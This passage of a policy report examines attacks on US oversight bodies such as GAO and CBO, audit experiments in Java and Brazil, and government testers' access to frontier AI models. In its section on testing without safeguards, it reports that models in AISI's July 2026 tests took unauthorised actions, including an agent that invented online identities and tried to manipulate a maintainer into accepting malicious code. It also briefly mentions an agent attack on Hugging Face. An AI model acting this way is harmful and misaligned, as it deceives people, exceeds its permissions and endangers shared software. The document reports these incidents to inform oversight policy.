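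CBO survived a more direct attack in July 2017, while Congress was trying to repeal the Affordable Care Act. A group of House Republicans proposed abolishing the 89-person division that prepares CBO's cost estimates. The House rejected the proposal by 309 votes to 116, which means many members who disliked CBO's health insurance estimates voted to keep the division.

### Who should succeed the Comptroller General

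The administration has also tried to influence GAO from within. In 2025 DOGE wanted to place a team there, as it had in many executive agencies. GAO refused, saying that it belongs to the legislative branch and is not subject to executive orders (Colorado Politics, *Senate and Trump on a collision course over the leadership*, 2025). That September, Vought said GAO "shouldn't exist".

Gene Dodaro's term as Comptroller General ended on 29 December 2025. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act lets the President install an acting head at most executive agencies, but CREW's *The changing of GAO's guard* points out that the law does not apply to GAO. Instead, the Comptroller General designates an acting successor. Orice Williams Brown, who had worked at GAO for 35 years, took over the next day. Because of this rule, the office stayed outside the President's control throughout 2026.

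Choosing a permanent successor has gone less smoothly. The selection commission consists of the leaders of both chambers and the senior members of two oversight committees. When one party controls both chambers, as Republicans did in 2026, it holds six of the ten seats. The commission never met. Soon after Republicans lost their majorities in the November elections, Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee that handles the nomination, gave Democrats less than 24 hours to suggest names. RedState, citing Roll Call, reported that the six Republican members sent the White House a list of three names. On 16 November Trump nominated one of the three, Vought's deputy Eric Ueland.

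Walker called the process "illegal". FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote* reports that he and Dodaro argued that the commission must develop its list jointly. RedState replies that the law does not explicitly require the parties to agree. That reading is fair, and six members could presumably outvote four, but it is hard to see how a commission can recommend anyone without meeting. Senator James Lankford, a Republican who supports Ueland, said he thought the White House had followed the letter of the law but was not sure about its spirit.

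Ueland has a clear conflict of interest, because GAO had issued 12 findings that his own office had violated the Impoundment Control Act, and only the Comptroller General can sue under that Act to make the administration release money. The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Last-Minute Scramble Sparks GOP Fury* reports that Senator Susan Collins gave this as her reason for concern, and that GAO had about two dozen inquiries open into the administration's spending. Ueland promised to be impartial and to take advice on when to stand aside. He also told senators that he had deliberately not read GAO's findings, so as not to prejudge them, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say Whether His Administration*. Reading the published findings would not have committed him to a position, and he could still reasonably have declined to rule on any case in advance.

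In an open letter, 540 former GAO employees wrote that if one party regards GAO's leader as partisan, "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss". Career staff might keep producing accurate reports that members of Congress no longer believed.

The Senate committee approved Ueland 8 to 7 on 1 December. Heckman (2026), in *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation*, reports that Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, has kept Ueland out of the group of nominees the Senate plans to confirm in a single vote. Tillis said on 2 December that he would keep blocking the nomination and that he objected to the process, not to Ueland, according to Political Wire's *Thom Tillis Confirms He’ll Keep Blocking Nominee* (2026). Republican leaders could still hold a separate vote, but only until early January, when Democrats take over the Senate.

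### Attacks by the overseen party and by the overseer

| Attack | Who made it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal of 17 inspectors general, 2025 | Overseen party | Succeeded, in breach of the notice rule |
| Withholding of their council's money, 2025 | Overseen party | OMB released part of it after senators complained |
| DOGE's attempt to place a team in GAO, 2025 | Overseen party | Failed, because GAO belongs to the legislative branch |
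| Nomination of an OMB official to lead GAO, 2026 | Overseen party, with help from the Senate majority | Undecided |
| Closure of OTA, 1995 | Overseer | Succeeded |
| Proposal to abolish CBO's cost-estimating division, 2017 | Part of the overseer | Failed in a House vote |
| Proposal to halve GAO's budget, 2025 | Part of the overseer | Failed in the Senate |
| Removal of the Hungarian council's staff, 2010 | Overseer, in line with the government's wishes | Succeeded |

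Eight cases chosen for their prominence cannot establish a general rule, but the two kinds of attack seem to call for different defences. The most important defence against the President was an office's position in government. GAO could turn DOGE away and choose its own acting head, while the inspectors general worked in agencies the President controlled and had only a procedural rule to protect them.

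Legal protection did very little against Congress itself, because a majority that can pass a law can also repeal it or stop funding the office. GAO and CBO survived because enough members of the majority party wanted to keep them. A second chamber helped GAO in 2025 but did not save OTA, since both chambers eventually agreed to close it. An office is probably safer if many members regularly use its work, including some who dislike its conclusions.

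### Are protected experts unaccountable?

The first argument against protection from dismissal is that it weakens voters' control over officials. Rogers (2026) writes in *The executive branch needs an executive* that "Voters can fire a president, not a commissioner." If the President cannot remove an official who makes rules or punishes people, voters who dislike what she does have nobody to blame. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, welcomes the Supreme Court's decision on similar grounds.

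This is a serious argument about officials who exercise power over the public, but it applies less well to staff who only report facts. A commissioner can fine a company, but CBO cannot stop a bill, and an inspector general cannot reverse an agency's decision. Elected members decide what to do about the staff's findings and answer to voters for it. Dismissing the staff can make a President less accountable, because voters and legislators then know less about what his agencies have done.

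Analysts do have some influence of their own. They choose which assumptions to use and often which programmes to examine, and a biased auditor could do a lot of harm in a 15-year term. GAO can also sue over impounded money, which goes beyond giving advice. OMB claimed that inspectors general had become partisan. That would be a good reason to remove particular people if OMB could show what each had done. Under the notice rule a President has to give that kind of explanation, so the rule does not protect a bad inspector general when the administration has evidence.

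Congress can also supervise its own experts without letting the executive dismiss them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Should Conduct Oversight of GAO during Its Leadership Transition* (2026) urged a House committee to use a hearing with GAO's acting head to examine GAO's performance. Such hearings, along with published methods and outside reviews of accuracy, let an overseer find and correct poor work. But hearings are useful only if members are looking for errors, and a majority that wants different answers can use them to threaten the experts.

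On balance, the accountability argument supports letting overseers remove their own analysts for stated reasons, but gives little support to letting the overseen party remove them at will. However, a long term protects whoever gets the job, including someone close to the people GAO audits. If the Senate confirms Ueland, Democrats could remove him in 2029 if they control both chambers and the presidency, as the budget analyst Bobby Kogan notes in Talking Points Memo's *GAOing Very Strongly*. They would still need one of the causes listed in the statute, and declining to sue over impounded money might not qualify, because the Impoundment Control Act allows the Comptroller General to sue but does not require it.

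## Measured effects of audit and analytic offices

An office can survive attacks on it and still have no effect. To measure its effect, researchers have to know what would have happened without it, but they cannot observe how the 2017 health votes would have gone without CBO. The best evidence comes from governments that oversee hundreds of similar bodies and can choose at random which ones to check. Those bodies are villages and small towns, which are very different from Congress or an AI developer.

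### Auditors and village roads in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages on Java that were each about to surface a dirt road with a government grant, typically about $8,800. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4 per cent of such projects. Olken randomly chose subdistricts and told their 283 study villages that auditors would certainly come, while the other 325 villages kept the usual small chance of an audit.

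To measure theft, Olken estimated what each finished road had cost to build and subtracted that from what the village said it had spent. His engineers dug ten samples out of each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and they asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Some material is lost without theft, for instance when sand blows off a truck, so Olken built four short test roads to find out how much loss to allow for.

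| Spending compared | Missing, usual audit risk | Missing, certain audit | Reduction | Reduction, comparing only within groups of similar subdistricts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 27.7% | 19.2% | 8.5 points (p = 0.058) | 4.8 points (p = 0.123) |
| Road and attached works, such as culverts | 29.1% | 19.9% | 9.1 points (p = 0.034) | 9.0 points (p = 0.008) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if audits had no effect. Olken summarizes the effect as a reduction of about eight points. The 4.8 in the table is his weakest estimate and comes from a comparison that effectively discards 13 of the 50 groups of subdistricts.

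The engineers took their measurements before the final audits. Villages that auditors had also visited during construction did no better than villages still waiting for an audit, so the effect seems to have come from the threat of an audit. Banks's model of agency budgets predicts the same thing.

Almost a fifth of the money went missing even when an audit was certain. The auditors found some fault in 90 per cent of villages, but mostly in the paperwork, such as missing receipts or unwritten tenders, and they rarely had enough evidence for a prosecution. They read their findings out at a public village meeting, which seems to have worried village heads who needed votes. Olken estimated that audits cut missing spending to about 6 per cent where the head faced re-election within two years.

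Officials also shifted to giving relatives paid work on the road, which the auditors did not examine. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get such work, and relatives of village officials 8 points more likely. On average, 30 per cent of households had such work. Olken thinks favouritism is the more likely explanation, though the relatives may have been better workers.

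The experiment also compared professional auditors with ordinary villagers. Olken had hundreds of invitations to the project's accountability meetings handed out, and in some villages they came with anonymous comment forms. More people attended, but missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, which he could not distinguish from no effect. Villagers protected their own wages, but few had much reason to count truckloads of gravel, which is a fair argument for paying someone to do it.

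Olken warns that his results cover one round of audits, and that auditors who return year after year may be easier to bribe. The experiment also could not test for the loss of initiative in Aghion and Tirole's model. The villages had fixed their designs and budgets before they heard about the audits, so the results could not show whether people propose fewer or worse projects when they expect to be checked.

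### The Brazilian lotteries

Since 2003 Brazil's Office of the Comptroller-General has drawn municipalities by public lottery and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for a week or two to check how it spent federal money. By February 2015 it had audited 1,949 municipalities, 272 of them more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) used the repeat audits to compare municipalities drawn in the same lottery, some of which had been audited before. Those audited before had 8 per cent less corruption. An audit also made later legal action, such as a police operation or a mayor's conviction, 20 per cent more likely.

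The 8 per cent effect in Brazil is smaller than Olken's result, where missing spending fell by about 30 per cent, but the two figures measure different effects. Olken compared a certain audit with an unlikely one. In Brazil both groups faced the same chance of a future audit, so the 8 per cent measures only the added effect of having already been audited and excludes any effect the lottery has on both groups.

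The 8 per cent estimate probably understates the effect of an audit, because mayors also learn from audits of their neighbours. In the 2016 working paper, Avis and colleagues found that each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5 per cent in municipalities with a local AM radio station and by 10.4 per cent in those with local television. They found no such effect where there were no local media. The rise in legal action was concentrated in municipalities with their own court district. In their model, 72 per cent of the fall in corruption comes from mayors' fear of legal consequences, but that share depends on the model's assumptions, while the 8 per cent estimate does not.

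The study's main weakness is that it counts corrupt acts rather than measuring how much money was stolen. The working paper estimates the saving at R$355,000 per municipality per year by assuming that the amount stolen falls in proportion to the number of acts. Mayors might also have learned to hide corruption better, but Avis and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. Audited municipalities did not shift their budgets between sectors, and auditors who returned to the same sectors did not find less corruption there. These checks are somewhat reassuring, but they cannot rule out corruption that the auditors missed.

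Later studies of Brazil and elsewhere mostly find effects in the same direction but differ on how far they reach. Avis and colleagues describe an experiment by Zamboni and Litschig in which the same office told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. The share of purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20 per cent. In Puerto Rico, Bobonis and co-authors found that audit reports published just before an election reduced corruption for a while, but the effect had faded by later rounds of audits. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, studied how the Brazilian audits affected appointed officials. The only short-run improvement they found was in managerial practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities. Avis and colleagues found no effect on mismanagement, so the audits seem to deter mayors from corruption more than they improve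 the offices that mayors run.

### Giving mayors research findings

Auditors look for wrongdoing, whereas the Congressional Budget Office mostly tells decision-makers what a choice is likely to do. The closest thing to a randomised test of such advice comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) randomly invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors at a 2016 convention to a 45-minute session on letters reminding people to pay their taxes. The speaker presented trials showing that such letters work. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and asked whether they sent reminders.

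In the uninvited group, 32 per cent did. Attending the session raised the figure by about 10 percentage points, but only 37.9 per cent of the invited mayors attended, so the average effect of an invitation was closer to 4 points. An office that sends its reports to every member of a legislature can probably expect an effect closer to 4 points than to 10.

The paper acknowledges that mayors might have adopted the letters after a recommendation with no evidence behind it. But a companion experiment with 764 municipal officials suggests that evidence mattered to them. They gave up part of an experimental budget, worth about $36 on average, to learn the results of studies on early childhood programmes, and they gave more weight to studies with larger samples. About a quarter did not change their estimates.

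Officials reported adoption themselves, and the interviewers reached 81 per cent of the municipalities. The choice of policy matters more. Hjort and colleagues picked reminder letters partly because they are cheap, easy and politically harmless. Acting on CBO's findings, by contrast, often requires a majority to give up something it has promised voters, as in 2025, when the Senate chose another baseline instead.

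### Fiscal councils and optimistic forecasts

The evidence for national bodies is weaker because no government will decide at random whether to create a budget office. The largest group to compare is fiscal councils, independent bodies that assess a government's budget plans and often its forecasts. Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, counted 39 of them at the end of 2016, including CBO and Hungary's much-reduced council. Two-thirds were in Europe, and two-thirds dated from 2007 or later. All publish analysis, but relatively few estimate the cost of individual measures, which takes a lot of staff. Some governments must "comply or explain", which means following the council's view or saying publicly why they disagree.

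Official forecasts tend to be too optimistic, which gives the councils a real problem to work on. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, examined forecasts from 33 countries and found that the average bias grew with the length of the forecast. For budget balances, it was about 0.2 per cent of GDP one year ahead and 1.5 per cent three years ahead. According to *Optimism is bad for fiscal outcomes*, growth in Europe turned out about one percentage point lower than governments had expected three years before, and more optimistic plans tended to go with worse deficits. Jonung and Larch, in *Improving fiscal policy in the EU*, had already concluded from such bias that somebody other than the finance ministry should make the forecasts.

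Frankel's favourite exception was Chile, where panels of outside experts estimate the long-run copper price and growth trend used in the budget, and where official forecasts were not too optimistic on average. But Chile is a single, well-run country, so its record is limited evidence. Beetsma and colleagues compared many countries over time, allowing for permanent differences between them. Having a fiscal council was associated with more accurate budget forecasts, possibly less optimistic ones, and better compliance with limits on deficits and spending. They call the evidence "tentative".

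The association between fiscal councils and better budgeting may not be causal, because a government that creates a council may already have decided to budget more carefully. This self-selection is less of a problem in Europe, where EU law required many governments to have an independent body. But the requirement arrived together with a debt crisis and stricter EU rules, either of which could have made finance ministries more careful. Councils also differ so much in staff and duties that an average effect may not describe any of them. Beetsma, Busse and colleagues found that budgets appeared to turn out better than projected where a council both worked on the economic forecast and attracted a lot of media attention. That fits the Brazilian radio result, although press coverage may partly reflect how seriously a country already takes its council.

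### Legislative staff and executive orders

A more direct test of the main question is whether an executive behaves differently when the legislature has more expertise. *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism* (Bolton and Thrower, 2016) applies this test to US presidents' executive orders from 1905 to 2013. An executive order lets a president direct the government without a new law, which is tempting when opponents control Congress. Before the mid-1940s, when Congress had few staff and little money of its own, presidents issued more orders under divided government. After Congress reorganised and hired professional staff, they issued fewer under divided government than at other times.

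The reversal is what one would expect if capable opponents make a President more cautious. But it rests on one break in one country's history, which coincided with the end of a world war and a lasting expansion of the federal government. Congress also changed its committees at about the same time as it hired staff, so nobody can say how much the staff contributed. Presidents could have switched to memoranda and other instruments that are not included in a count of orders. The period of high capacity starts almost thirty years before CBO existed, so the result concerns Congress's resources in general and cannot be credited to any one office.

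### What GAO and the inspectors general claim for themselves

GAO reported that its work produced $67.5 billion in financial benefits in fiscal year 2024, or about $76 for every dollar it cost. It also reports that agencies have usually carried out around three-quarters of its recommendations after four years.

To claim a financial benefit, GAO's staff must show that an agency or Congress took some action, normally within the previous two years, and that GAO's work helped to bring it about. The savings estimate must come from a source outside GAO, with identifiable costs deducted, and for some actions it can cover several years. Other GAO staff review the claim. These accounting rules are sensible and probably keep out the more exaggerated claims, but they do not establish what would have happened without GAO's work.

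GAO can count the whole saving from a change even if the agency was already planning it, or if a GAO report was only one of several reasons Congress acted. If an inspector general recommended the same change, both offices can count the full amount. Savings per dollar of GAO's budget also vary widely, from $338 in 2019 to $76 in 2024, because a few very large items dominate the total. These figures are averages, and GAO presumably looks first where it expects the largest savings. The 2024 figure therefore does not imply that another million dollars for GAO would save another $76 million, or that halving its budget would cost the Treasury in proportion.

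Inspectors general use a looser measure. Their council reported about $93 billion in "potential savings" for fiscal year 2023, roughly $26 for each dollar spent on their offices. Much of this is money that agency managers agreed they could recover or put to better use, but some of it is never recovered.

Adoption rates have a different weakness, because the office being measured writes the recommendations. An auditor who wants a high score can recommend what the agency already planned to do, or ask for a new written procedure instead of a change the agency would find painful. A rate of 75 per cent could mean that agencies accepted all the easy recommendations and rejected all the important ones. Tracking what happened to recommendations that the agency initially opposed would be more informative.

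Olken's study of villages in Java offers a rough comparison, because it used a control group to estimate what would have happened without audits. Each audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468, or $1.40 for every dollar spent. Counting longer-lasting roads and villagers' time as well, he estimates a net gain of about $245 per village. GAO examines programmes many thousands of times larger than a village road, so its true return could easily be much higher than $1.40. Its figures also exclude savings from agencies that behave better because GAO might examine them, whereas the whole effect in Java came from this kind of deterrence. Still, Olken's ratio is the only one of these based on a proper comparison, and it is by far the smallest, so the claim of $76 deserves considerable scepticism.

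### From road audits to tests of AI models

Nobody appears to have run a comparable study of an AI testing institute, so any estimate of its effect has to come from studies of other audit and analytic offices. How well that estimate applies depends on what the institute's staff are checking.

Olken could check a road project by digging up the road. Records can similarly settle some questions about an AI developer, such as whether it ran the tests it says it ran, whether the model it released is the one the testers saw, and whether the monitoring it promised exists. The audit studies give good reason to think that developers would take more care if they expected someone to check. But those audited in Java and Brazil also had something to fear, such as an angry village meeting, an election or a court. An institute that depends on a developer's consent and cannot publish its findings gives developers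 much less to fear, so it should not be expected to achieve the 8 per cent and 30 per cent reductions found in those studies.

Tests of what an AI model can do differ from audits because they estimate an ability and then a future risk. If testers fail to get dangerous help from a model, they can't check that result directly, as auditors can by digging up a road. In this respect the work is closer to forecasting, and the results for fiscal councils look more relevant. But a growth forecast can be compared with the actual figure within a year or two, and after enough years anyone can judge how good a council's forecasts were. Serious misuse of a model may be rare, and if a bad test result leads the developer to add safeguards, nobody will observe what the model would have done without them. Testers can find some of the dangers they missed by repeating old tests with better methods or by tracking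 what users manage to do after release, but these checks will seldom reveal false alarms.

The relatives who got jobs on the Javanese roads suggest another difficulty. A developer that knows which tests are coming can improve its model on those and neglect the rest. Brazil's auditors partly avoid this by choosing at random which sectors and projects to inspect, so mayors cannot know which to prepare. AI testers could likewise vary their tests and keep some secret.

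The mayors in Hjort's experiment are the nearest parallel to a minister or chief executive reading an institute's report. They acted on good evidence when doing so was easy. Developers may well respond similarly to a finding they can address by adjusting a filter, but the experiment gives no reason to expect evidence alone would persuade a company to delay a launch while its competitors went ahead.

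Better evidence would be hard to get by comparing developers, since there are too few to divide into groups. An institute could instead randomise within each company. If a developer has made forty commitments about its safeguards, the staff could draw ten at random, announce that they will check those, and later inspect all forty. The difference between the share of the ten that were kept and the share of the other thirty would be a first estimate of how much the prospect of a check affects compliance.

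## Access to frontier models for government testers

A government tester can usually buy access to a released AI model like any other customer. For almost everything else it needs the developer's help, and developers differ in how much they give. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) maps the kinds of access outsiders might get and how each could go wrong. It was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security research institute, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project, and the paper deals with private evaluators, so its risk ratings are only a rough guide for government testing.

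### Seven levels of access

Hurel and colleagues rate a risk as high when a kind of access is a primary means of attack, medium when it makes the attack noticeably easier, and low when it contributes only indirectly. They call these ratings indicative. The table applies the ratings to seven levels of access. The RUSI matrix has no separate rows for unreleased models, reduced safeguards or written reasoning, so the table uses the nearest row for each.

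| What testers get | What they can find out | Main security risks |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the released product | Whether an ordinary user can get dangerous help | Ways round the safeguards spread (high); a rival copies the model by querying it heavily (medium) |
| The model before release | What it can do that earlier models could not | The same, and test results leak (high) |
| The model with safeguards reduced | What it could do for someone who got past the safeguards | Someone uses it to cause harm (medium) |
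| The model's written reasoning | How it reached an answer, and whether it noticed the test | A rival trains its own model on the reasoning (medium) |
| Fine-tuning, which is further training on the testers' own examples | Whether a determined attacker could bring out abilities that ordinary prompts do not | Someone tampers with the model or strips out its safeguards (high) |
| Activations and weights, the numbers inside the model | Whether signs inside the model fit what it writes | Theft (high); accidental exposure (high) |
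| Company records and staff | How the company trained, tested and uses the model | A rival reconstructs its methods (high); records leak (high) |

Government testers may add little to the risk even where the rating is high. Querying a model is the main way to find a route around its safeguards, but every customer of a released model can query it, so a few testers doing the same makes little difference.

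Testers who can only query a model have to guess why it answers as it does. Hurel and colleagues, drawing on work by Stephen Casper and others, note that they may guess wrong, that they can try only a limited number of prompts, and that their choice of prompts biases the results. But they don't need deeper access to prove that an attack on the product works.

The same methods work on an unreleased model, and the results can still affect the launch. Testers at this stage typically get a checkpoint, a version saved during development, so they also need to know what the developer changed afterwards.

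#### Testing without safeguards

AISI's recent cyber tests show both the value and the danger of reducing a model's safeguards. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, its staff ran 122 tests in which models had internet access and the developers' filters against cyberattacks were switched off. According to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), the models took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of those tests, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented online identities and tried to persuade a maintainer to approve the code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm.

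These results are weak evidence of what ordinary customers would see, because the product they use has its filters on. They do show what might happen if someone got past the filters. They also reveal the risk that a model misbehaves on its own. Hurel and colleagues mention this risk but leave it out of the RUSI matrix, which rates only risks that people cause, deliberately or by accident. A government tester has to guard a model against theft and also prevent it from reaching outsiders on its own.

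#### Reasoning, fine-tuning and the inside of the model

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and customers may see only a summary. The full version can help testers tell whether a model failed a hacking task because it lacked the skill or because it did not try, which matters when a test result looks reassuring. The steps are not conclusive evidence, since they may leave out what produced the answer.

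Developers worry that letting testers see a model's full reasoning would make the model easier to copy. OpenAI said in 2025 that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, might have used large-scale automated queries to train its own models on the output of OpenAI's. DeepSeek would have needed only the kind of access that OpenAI sells.

Fine-tuning can strengthen the weakest kind of finding, that a model cannot do something dangerous. Testers train the model on examples of the task and then test it again. If it still fails, the finding is more convincing, although better training might still produce the ability. Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model the riskiest kind of access overall. Their concern about tampering is that the change would affect everyone who later uses the model, so most of that danger disappears if testers train a separate copy and the developer deletes it afterwards.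 Someone could still misuse the copy before then.

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with the full set and enough computing power can run the model. Activations are the numbers it computes while handling a particular request. Researchers study activations for signs of things that don't appear in the model's output, such as whether it has recognised a test. They can do this on the developer's computers without taking a copy of the weights. This matters because a developer can close a tester's account but can't get leaked weights back. In February 2023, Meta gave its model LLaMA to approved researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

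Testers can learn things from company records and staff that no test of the model can show, such as whether the company found a danger and stopped looking into it, or what work the model already does in-house. So this level of access matters most for decisions about training and internal use. It also puts the company's secret methods at risk. In 2025 US prosecutors accused a former Google employee of stealing information about the computing systems on which Google trains its AI.

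### Access by agreement

The American arrangements began in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda promising the US AI Safety Institute access to their models before and after release. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding. The institute, by then called CAISI, later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

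Under these agreements, CAISI tests models before and after public release and does research with their developers. Developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which suits subjects such as weapons or hacking. Staff from other parts of government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts.

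CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased advanced models, so developers evidently cooperate regularly. But NIST does not say how many of the evaluations took place before release, or how often a developer changed a model or a launch as a result. Its announcement also mentions no access deeper than the third level in the table, the model with safeguards reduced.

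Britain has similar arrangements. It signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July. Bathgate notes in *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI* that the OpenAI memorandum is voluntary and has no legal force. The memorandum raised the possibility of a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI, but it also covered AI in public services and OpenAI's possible investments in Britain. A government that wants investment from a company may be reluctant to quarrel with it over access to a model.

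AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI was getting the recent core frontier models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In return, the companies get pre-deployment evaluations from AISI, which have identified dozens of vulnerabilities, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

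Narayan had been less forthcoming in January, when a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release. He replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models AISI can test, because of commercial and security sensitivities. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the exchange. The policy leaves Parliament dependent on ministers and journalists to find out when a developer has stopped cooperating, though there may be good reasons to keep an unreleased model secret.

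### How consent failed in September 2026

When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without AISI having tested it, the company said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others, including international partners. Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

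A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that a senior US official said Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before foreign partners saw the models. The official also said that the developers were American companies and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model.

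AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release that month. If the official was right about the policy, US testers had presumably finished with Astra early enough for AISI to test it too. The White House was asking to go first and had not asked for a permanent ban. But if a developer launched a model as soon as the American tests ended, AISI would have no time to test it before release.

Mythos 5.1 is the only model that reports clearly identify as withheld from AISI, and the evidence for it is good. The evidence is much weaker for three models launched on 22 September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly connected the White House's request with these three, and IT Pro described Anthropic as having declined for a second time. However, neither company had answered IT Pro's questions, and no official appears to have confirmed that AISI missed any of the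 three.

The White House then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again give AISI early access, and The Business Times relayed the report in *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, confirmed it in a speech the next day. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for getting ministers and technology executives to talk. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1, it lasted 40 days.

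Access is therefore permitted again, but there is less evidence that AISI has received the models. Narayan's statement that "we will be able to test the latest generation of models" was a prediction. The White House had withdrawn an objection but had not required any developer to hand anything over. Neither Anthropic nor the British government appears to have said whether AISI has since received Mythos 5.1. Asked how long the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

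### What EU officials can demand

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 provides a legal basis for access. Article 91 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand the documentation that the Act requires a developer to keep. The Commission can also ask for "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". It must give its reasons, set a deadline and warn the developer of the fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

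Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model if the information it obtained under Article 91 is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, broadly a serious danger that could spread across the EU, especially after a warning from the Commission's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can demand access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". (An API lets other programs send requests to the model.) It can also appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

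The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since 2 August 2026. A developer that refuses access or misleads the Commission risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Access through an API clearly includes queries. The words "further appropriate technical means" could also cover fine-tuning, access to activations, or a version of the model without safeguards, but Article 92 mentions none of these, and a developer could argue that one of them was not appropriate in a particular case. Source code reveals less than one might expect, because a model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights. Article 91 gives the Commission a strong claim to records, but neither article mentions interviews with employees.

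A separate code of practice is more specific about the depth of access. Developers that sign it promise to give independent outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to the model's internals and to versions without safeguards where appropriate. As Hurel and colleagues point out, nobody has settled what counts as sufficient.

A bigger limitation of the EU's powers is that the Commission probably could not insist on testing a model before its release, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. AISI has no comparable legal powers, but it sees models earlier when developers cooperate. That early access is more useful for decisions about release than a right that begins after launch. The Commission is better placed to decide whether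 a model should be withdrawn, because the developer cannot lawfully refuse when the questions become difficult.

### The clause in Britain's cyber security bill

On 12 October, the day of Narayan's speech, the British government said it would consider strengthening its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect services such as hospitals and utilities from AI-related risks. In the same announcement, summarised in HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), it promised to look at how to identify and report near misses. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were already working on how to respond to incidents involving autonomous AI agents.

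A week later ministers tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and to prevent repeats. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece critical of the clause, describes much broader powers. On Smith's reading, officials could "inspect AI companies, test their platforms and require developers to test their models", and ministers could impose sanctions on companies that refused. A developer, even one based abroad, could fall under the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model.

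Both descriptions could be accurate, because a government can write a very broad power for a narrow purpose. Much will depend on secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers plan to make after consulting the industry. But if the developer comes under the bill as a supplier, the clause applies much more naturally to models that British companies already use than to models nobody has bought yet. It might help officials investigate an attack by an AI agent, though it would be a weak basis for demanding access to a model like Mythos 5.1 before its launch.

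Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments on statutory powers for AISI, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, which connects them with incidents such as the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Any such law would have to define what developers must submit. eWEEK asks whether a testing duty would cover only the underlying model or also an agent equipped with tools, passwords and a network connection. In AISI's July tests, a model approached a real software maintainer, which it could not have done without an internet connection. This suggests that the duty should cover both.

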